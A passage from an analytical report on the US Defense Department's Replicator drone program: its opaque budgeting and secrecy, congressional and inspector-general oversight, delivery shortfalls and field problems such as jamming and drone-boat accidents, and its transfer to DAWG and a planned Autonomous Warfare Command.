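Both rows are estimates of a plan, not records of spending. The lower estimate leaves out fire control units, training, spare parts, testing and any money to expand the factory. The higher estimate includes at least the fire control units, but it is based on a smaller purchase, and larger orders usually lower the price. The Army may also have paid for some of the munitions from LASSO's own budget. Because Mingus's "next year" ran across two fiscal years, it may be fairer to compare the estimates with the full $1 billion, of which the Switchblades would be 10 to 23 percent. Most of Replicator's money probably went to systems whose quantities and prices are both unknown.

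### The argument over what to disclose

DoD withheld so much information for operational security. Hicks said DoD would reveal details "at a time and place and manner of our choosing". An official told DiNardo that DoD would not say where Replicator was in the budget, partly because it did not want to make things too easy for adversaries. The official said that Hicks personally decided what to "reveal or conceal". The policy did "hamstring us a little bit" in explaining the program, the official said, but the full story was for congressional committees in a classified setting.

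Defense Daily's *DoD To Submit Replicator Spending Plan To Congress In Coming Days* (2024) reported in January that DoD had been briefing lawmakers on funding and its plans for buying the systems. In February, a Pentagon spokesman told DefenseScoop that the department had notified the relevant committees of the specific systems it was requesting.

A Senate aide gave C4ISRNET a less flattering account, saying that officials first mentioned specific systems at a briefing in March. The aide added, "We need to get more into the details." Both accounts could be true if DoD gave some committees the names in writing before it briefed others. But at least one Senate office still felt poorly informed more than a month after DoD had asked to move the money.

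In the spending act, lawmakers gave Hicks 60 days to brief the House and Senate defense appropriations subcommittees on how the military would use each system and what it would cost to buy and sustain through 2029, DefenseScoop's *Congress to DOD* reported. They also asked for the rules on what was classified. The Congressional Record shows that they wanted "updated" spending profiles, which suggests that they had already seen some figures. If DoD complied, the appropriators have seen a breakdown by system that is not public.

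The Congressional Research Service nevertheless considers whether Congress has enough information a key issue. Some members said they had found it difficult to learn about Replicator and asked for briefings. The service warns that a lack of information, "either in the classified or unclassified realms", could raise doubts about whether DoD had properly analyzed the program's capabilities and costs. This complaint is more serious than the one about secrecy from the public, because operational security does not justify withholding information from lawmakers cleared to see it.

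In January 2026, more than two years into the program, the service still wrote that DoD was "reportedly in the process" of giving such briefings. That wording may be out of date, as at least one other item in the same report was.

Executives at some firms with Replicator contracts told The Washington Times that even they did not know the program's target number. Replicator was supposed to persuade companies to invest in production, and knowing the total would help them judge whether more orders were likely. They could still plan their factories around their own orders without it.

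DoD did not become more open after the deadline passed. In September 2025, a defense official said only that the administration was moving "proven Replicator capabilities" to their users, and declined to discuss status, cost or progress, according to DefenseScoop's *DOD touts ‘successful transition’ for Replicator initiative*.

### The inspector general's review

DoD's inspector general, its internal watchdog, has examined how DoD chose the first tranche, but the findings are secret. The DoD Office of Inspector General's *Project Announcement* (2024), dated 29 July, describes the aim as determining how effectively the services and DIU had selected systems to meet Indo-Pacific Command's needs. This is the central question about the first tranche because the selection favored products that were already mature.

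The DoD Office of Inspector General issued its *Evaluation of the Replicator 1.1 Initiative’s Selected All-Domain, Attritable Autonomous Systems' Ability* (2025) on 2 September, a few days after the deadline for fielding the systems. The report's public page has a title, a report number and a notice that the report is classified and that "no redacted version is available". Anyone who wants more has to file a Freedom of Information Act request. The Congressional Research Service was still calling the investigation "ongoing" four months after the report was issued.

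A report that compares weapons with a commander's war plans would contain classified material whatever its conclusions, so the secrecy is not a sign of bad findings. But inspectors general can often release a short summary or a list of recommendations, and without one, outsiders cannot tell whether the office found a serious problem.

GAO does not appear to have published a review of Replicator. In January 2026, the Congressional Research Service still listed ordering one as an option for Congress. GAO's closest work is a classified March 2025 report on the Navy's autonomous vessels, which has a public summary. In it, GAO warned that the Navy risked not meeting the fleet's urgent needs. Navy officials had told GAO that unclear responsibilities were causing confusion. The summary may be relevant to Replicator's drone boats, but it is not evidence about how DoD chose or paid for them.

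### Whether names, quantities and costs need the same secrecy

Operational security is a poor reason for withholding the Switchblade 600's name. An enemy who knows which model a military has chosen can study it and prepare a defense, which is a good argument for secrecy about a new long-range weapon that no one has seen in combat. But Ukraine was already using the Switchblade 600, AeroVironment was openly advertising it, and the press had named it as a Replicator pick three months before DoD did. DefenseScoop (2024) had also reported other picks that DoD did not identify in May, including interceptors linked to a Navy special warfare program. Official confirmation is still more useful to an enemy than an anonymous report, but the difference is small for a product already on the market.

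The argument for secrecy is strongest for quantities. China would like to know how many drones it might face and where, and uncertainty could make it prepare for more than there are. But DoD has not consistently kept quantities secret. Mingus gave a rough number for the Switchblade in a hearing, and the Army later published the exact number of LASSO rounds it wanted for 2026. Secrecy could also undermine Replicator's aim of helping to deter China, because a force that China cannot see may deter it less. After August 2025, keeping the target secret also helped DoD by hiding how far the program had missed it.

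Costs are the hardest details to justify keeping secret, because knowing a drone's price does not help anyone jam it or shoot it down. The best argument for secrecy is that someone who knows both a system's price and the total spent on it can estimate how many DoD bought. But DoD could prevent that by withholding only one of the two figures. It could publish unit prices and keep each system's total secret.

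Outsiders would also need prices to judge whether the systems were "attritable." The Wall Street Journal, as quoted by Responsible Statecraft, reported that some were unreliable, or "so expensive or slow to be manufactured" that DoD could not buy enough of them. Without unit prices, the public cannot tell which systems were too expensive.

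## How many systems reached troops and how they performed

By its August 2025 deadline, Replicator had delivered hundreds of systems to US troops, well short of the "multiple thousands" Hicks had promised. DoD has never published an exact count, so the figure comes mainly from what two people said at public events a week apart.

Allen, who had directed Replicator 1 at DIU, told the Brookings panel on 21 August that the team had delivered hundreds of drones by the time he left "a couple of months ago". He stressed that they had gone to operational units and not just to "some exercise in Indiana". He said the makers were still building thousands more under contract.

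On 28 August, Sarah Pearson, DIU's director of commercial engagement, said AeroVironment had delivered "hundreds" of Switchblades to a customer who had fielded them. According to Aviation Today, this was the first number DoD had given for Switchblade deliveries under Replicator. Pearson would not name the customer. If it was the Army, as seems likely, the Army had missed its plan to field more than 1,000 by mid-2025.

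The two counts overlap, but Allen counted every type of drone up to about June, while Pearson seems to have counted one product up to late August. She also told reporters, "We were able to field hundreds, not multiple 1,000s". This matches the wording of the target for the whole program, so she may have been referring to all of it. The total, including scout drones and boats as well as Switchblades, could have passed 1,000 by the end of August, but nobody has said on the record that it did.

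A September 2025 Congressional Research Service report, quoted by The Washington Times, attributed the figure of "only hundreds" to "one former defense official". That official is very likely Allen, so the report is probably not a third source. DefenseScoop asked defense officials to confirm what Allen and Pearson had said, but they did not.

Allen still called the outcome "a win and sort of mission accomplished". He was counting drones on contract as well as those delivered, and comparing the result with units that had started with nothing. *The Pentagon's 'Replicator' drone bonanza faces an uncertain future* (Robertson, 2025) reports that Hicks made two promises in 2023: to field thousands of drones and to learn how to buy such weapons faster. Allen could point to progress on the second. Pearson said DIU considered "the problem set to have been met" and described Replicator as a "prototype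 effort" that DIU was now handing over.

These are fair points about what the program achieved, but they don't measure it against Hicks's promise to field thousands of systems within two years. Delivery matters because troops can't use drones that are still on order, and Replicator missed its target.

### What troops and testers found

Allen also gave the most favorable report from the field. He said an Army brigade commander visited the Replicator office in about May 2025. The brigade had no modern drones when the commander took over a year earlier, but Replicator had since supplied it with Switchblade 600s, Ghost-Xs and C-100s. In recent exercises, the commander had found them to be among the brigade's most lethal systems. The Army bought the Ghost-X and C-100 as scouts, so they presumably contributed by finding targets for other weapons. The brigade's staff then spent about an hour going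 through what still needed fixing. Allen called the list "pretty long" and said the Army and DIU were still working on it.

This praise is secondhand, comes from one unit, and concerns exercises rather than combat. Allen did not say what the faults were. He said the commander had been showing the drones to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth in Poland, so the best account of Replicator drones in use comes from a unit that was in Europe, although DoD created the program for the Pacific. An Army photograph published by DefenseScoop shows a soldier of the 25th Infantry Division firing a Switchblade 600 during training in Hawaii, so at least some reached a Pacific unit, though the caption does not mention Replicator.

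The Switchblade's most serious reported weakness is its vulnerability to jamming, which an Army intelligence center had warned about. The Wall Street Journal's sources also said the weapon had struggled in Ukraine. The warning is plausible because an enemy who breaks the radio link early in the flight can leave the munition without a target. Jamming should matter less once the operator has locked on to a target, because the munition then steers itself, but the operator cannot call off the attack without the link.

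Besides the improvements it described to the Journal, AeroVironment was making radios and satellite-navigation parts easier to swap, according to *AeroVironment eyes new factory, drone launches for Switchblade* (Losey, 2025). This should help users respond to new kinds of jamming. But the Army had turned down the newer models for Replicator, so unless it has since upgraded its Replicator munitions, they lack at least some of these improvements. Neither the Army's analysis nor any test of the newer models against jamming appears to be public, so it is hard to judge how large the weakness was or how much of it AeroVironment has fixed.

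Coordinating several drones was harder than operating one. In Project Kahuna, a 2024 exercise in the Pacific, Anduril's software connected drones from several manufacturers. People familiar with the exercise told the Journal that the drones struggled at times to coordinate and perform tasks when they were out of the operator's sight, as most drones would be in a Pacific war. The exercise probably used an early version of the software, however, because DIU did not announce Anduril's Replicator software contract until November 2024.

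Kumar told the Brookings panel that complexity goes through a "step change" at around 30 systems, and that the technology was not ready yet. Part of the problem was a late start. After Hicks promised thousands of systems, Kumar said, "we all went to hardware", and she wished she had thought about software and data earlier. Allen said the team spent about six months collecting test and operational data from different parts of DoD, because developers needed it in one place before they could do much else.

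An August 2025 event in California, meant to showcase Replicator's technology, had several failures. According to people who took part, the rudder on a BlackSea boat failed and the boat drifted away. A possible fault in the launch tubes delayed the launch of an Anduril drone, and software on several boats misidentified objects or missed them. The drone may have been the Altius-600, but it could not have been the Ghost-X, which takes off like a helicopter and needs no tube.

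Some participants told the Journal that the exercise was a success and that mishaps are a normal part of taking risks. Palmer Luckey, Anduril's founder, said that "very, very good things" had come from Replicator, but agreed that DoD could have been clearer about what it was doing. Pearson made a similar argument about testing in general, saying that it is better for machines to collide than for a person to "pay the price". That is a good reason to test prototypes hard, but it is less convincing for the BlackSea boats because the company was already building dozens of them a month.

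### The drone-boat accidents

In the first of two accidents that summer, Reuters reported, a BlackSea boat suddenly accelerated during a Navy test and capsized the support boat towing it. The support boat's captain went into the water, was rescued and declined medical attention. A few weeks later, in July 2025, a drone boat stalled during another test off California. While officials were trying to fix the software, a second drone boat hit it from the side, flew over its deck and landed back in the water. BlackSea had built one of the two boats, and its rival Saronic had built the other.

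A person with direct knowledge told Jeans that both accidents came from a mixture of software failures and human error, including a breakdown in communication between the boats' own systems and the outside software that steered them. DIU then indefinitely paused a contract worth nearly $20 million with L3Harris, which supplied control software for some of the boats. Jeans did not identify the contract, but it was probably L3Harris's Replicator contract for software to coordinate drones. L3Harris said it stood behind the safety of its product. The Navy, Saronic and BlackSea declined to comment on the accidents.

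Jeans did not say whether DoD had bought the boats in these accidents through Replicator. The evidence that it did is fairly strong for BlackSea's boat, because the Journal's sources described the purchase of hundreds of the company's GARC boats as one of Replicator's missteps. The Navy had committed at least $160 million to BlackSea. There is no comparable evidence for Saronic's boat. Saronic had earned at least $20 million from prototype agreements but had not announced a major contract. Jeans's article is also less reliable on the program than on the accidents. It said the first Replicator systems had yet to be announced, although DoD had named the Switchblade 15 months earlier.

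The Journal's sources said that the military contributed to the software trouble by repeatedly changing the software on the GARCs, which raised costs and caused setbacks. Stephen Feinberg, who succeeded Hicks as deputy secretary, questioned in a July meeting whether some of the Navy's uncrewed vessels were worth their cost, according to people briefed on the meeting.

Allen, by contrast, thought the boats would be Replicator's most important result. He expected that the Navy's fleet of uncrewed surface vessels would probably be the world's largest by the late 2020s. He could be right about its size even if the critics are right about how well it works.

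### Why so few arrived on time

Officials and executives, most of whom had an interest in blaming someone else, gave The Washington Times several explanations for the shortfall. Some in the industry said DoD's buying process made it difficult, if not impossible, to get from a contract award to a fielded system in the time Hicks had allowed.

The Army signed its large Switchblade contract in August 2024 and chose the Ghost-X and C-100 that September, which left the makers less than a year before the deadline. DoD announced the rest of the second tranche only nine months before it. Some of the companies therefore had a year or less of Hicks's two-year schedule left when they could start on large orders.

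Manufacturing then took time to expand. Losey reported that AeroVironment, which had once made very few Switchblade 600s, was producing about 500 Switchblades a month by October 2025, but that figure covers all models, including much smaller ones. Some of The Washington Times' sources also suggested that wildfires in California had slowed production at some plants, which they did not name. Some systems were missing because they were unfinished when they were chosen, but that doesn't explain the missing Switchblades, which were already in use in Ukraine.

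Two former officials pointed to the change of administration in January 2025. One said the Trump administration treated Replicator as "an extremely low priority" because it was a Biden program. The other said the military services bought fewer drones during the transition, so DIU had to buy some itself. These accounts are plausible, and both Kumar and Allen said at Brookings that senior leaders' attention limits how many programs like Replicator DoD can run.

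But fewer orders in early 2025 would mostly have reduced deliveries after August, because companies need months to fill an order. Senior officials told Robertson that January that the program was on schedule, and according to Allen, thousands of drones were on contract by the summer. If both are right, DoD had placed the orders and the drones came late. Slow contracting and production are therefore better explanations than a lack of orders, although more interested leaders might have sped up deliveries.

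Even full delivery would have been a modest test of American industry. Kumar said Replicator's quantities had not really strained supply chains the way an order for hundreds of thousands would. Allen was particularly worried about batteries, because nearly all processing of the minerals they need takes place abroad.

### The move to DAWG

DIU ran Replicator until August 2025, when its director, Doug Beck, resigned. In November the Pentagon confirmed to The Washington Times (2025) that it had moved the entire portfolio to the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group (DAWG), a new organization within US Special Operations Command. Lieutenant General Francis Donovan, the command's vice commander, became DAWG's director. The Journal's sources said that Pentagon leaders were worried about the program's pace and had given DAWG less than two years to deliver the drones they wanted.

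Officials disagreed about the move. Some feared that a small special-operations community would be less accessible to the rest of the military, which Replicator was supposed to change. Others replied that the command has long been good at developing new equipment, and that DIU had always planned to hand the program over. Kumar called the transfer "natural at this point". The Pentagon described Replicator as one of many times it had bypassed its own buying system, and said the program was not a template for Hegseth's reforms.

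By March 2026, DAWG had a new director, Major General Steven Marks, who testified at the Senate Armed Services Committee hearing *To Receive Testimony on the American Small Drone Industrial Base* (2026). He described DAWG's mission as matching what commanders need with new technology and what industry can produce, and said, "This model is working." Nobody at the hearing mentioned Replicator, and Marks gave no delivery figures. He offered to discuss undersea systems and other specifics in a classified session.

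Asked about distances in the Pacific, Marks said DoD had to look at attack drones that could go "a lot further than what we currently are designing". When DoD chose the Switchblade, its advertised range was a little over 40 km, which is very short for a theater of that size.

By then, DoD's attention had moved to other drones. Drone Dominance, a separate program for small attack drones, was about to order 30,000 of them, many times Replicator's total, at $5,000 each. The chairman, Senator Roger Wicker, said that DAWG would lead on larger one-way attack drones and small uncrewed boats. He added that US forces had just fired one-way attack drones in combat for the first time, using the LUCAS, a copy of Iran's Shahed-136, in the war with Iran.

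The LUCAS may be connected to Replicator. Kumar had said at Brookings that "we started to work on" a low-cost copy of the Shahed, and the second tranche included secret long-range strike weapons. But she did not say whether the copy was part of Replicator or a separate DIU project, and DoD has not linked the LUCAS to Replicator.

For the five aircraft that DoD named, most of the public evidence of delivery dates from 2025:

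| System | Delivery or use | Latest known status |
|---|---|---|
| Switchblade 600 | "Hundreds" delivered and fielded by August 2025 | Army ordered a newer version in February 2026 |
| Ghost-X and C-100 | An Army brigade had both by May 2025, no count | Army and DIU were fixing faults in August 2025 |
| Altius-600 | No count | Allen listed it among Replicator's purchases for the Marine Corps in August 2025 |
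| Enterprise Test Vehicle | No known fielding | Allen called it "more of a developmental effort" in August 2025 |

In October 2025, AeroVironment, which makes the Switchblade 600, was also offering the Army a possible successor, the Switchblade 400, which has a similar warhead but weighs less than 40 pounds. The company planned to open a factory in Salt Lake City in late 2026 or early 2027 and eventually raise production to several thousand Switchblades a month.

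### The planned Autonomous Warfare Command

DoD has since reorganized its drone programs twice more. Hegseth created a single manager for uncrewed systems in a Pentagon memo dated 29 June 2026, *Establishment of the Direct Reporting Portfolio Manager for Unmanned Systems*. Breaking Defense (2026) reported that the manager would answer to Feinberg and take over much of the services' drone work, including all small aircraft and almost all sea vehicles. DefenseScoop's *Hegseth realigning DOD's scattered unmanned and autonomy work under new drone boss* quotes a description of the post as the "single joint integrator" for nearly all of DoD's drones.

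DAWG's director now also works under this manager, but DAWG keeps its existing staff structure, according to Inside Unmanned Systems' *Pentagon Consolidates Unmanned Systems Under New Portfolio Manager*. In August the Navy created its own manager for robotic systems to work alongside DoD's (U.S. Navy, *Department of the Navy Establishes Direct Reporting Portfolio Manager*, 2026). At least three offices therefore seem to share responsibility for drone boats.

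On 30 September, Hegseth announced a larger change, an Autonomous Warfare Command under a four-star officer. Vincent (2026), in *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command*, reported that it would have some of the powers of a military service and would both buy and use drones. Each service will also set up a component of the command, according to Myers and Tucker (2026), in *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss 'generational change' of Autonomous Warfare Command*. Owen West, who had become DIU's director, took leave to run the team preparing for the command.

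West and his deputy set out the schedule in an internal memo of 30 November, which Vincent (2026) obtained and reported in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*. They plan to consult Congress on the command's powers by the end of December, send President Trump a nominee for commander by 7 January 2027, and have the command working at a basic level by 1 October 2027. A new command of this kind needs legislation, but they wrote that the defense secretary can delegate existing powers if Congress does not pass it.

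Vincent's account of the memo mentions neither DAWG nor Replicator. The new command will probably absorb DAWG's work, because it is meant to bring the military's scattered drone efforts under one headquarters and its mission is close to the one Marks described. But DoD has not announced this, and DAWG could instead continue as a development group that supplies the command.
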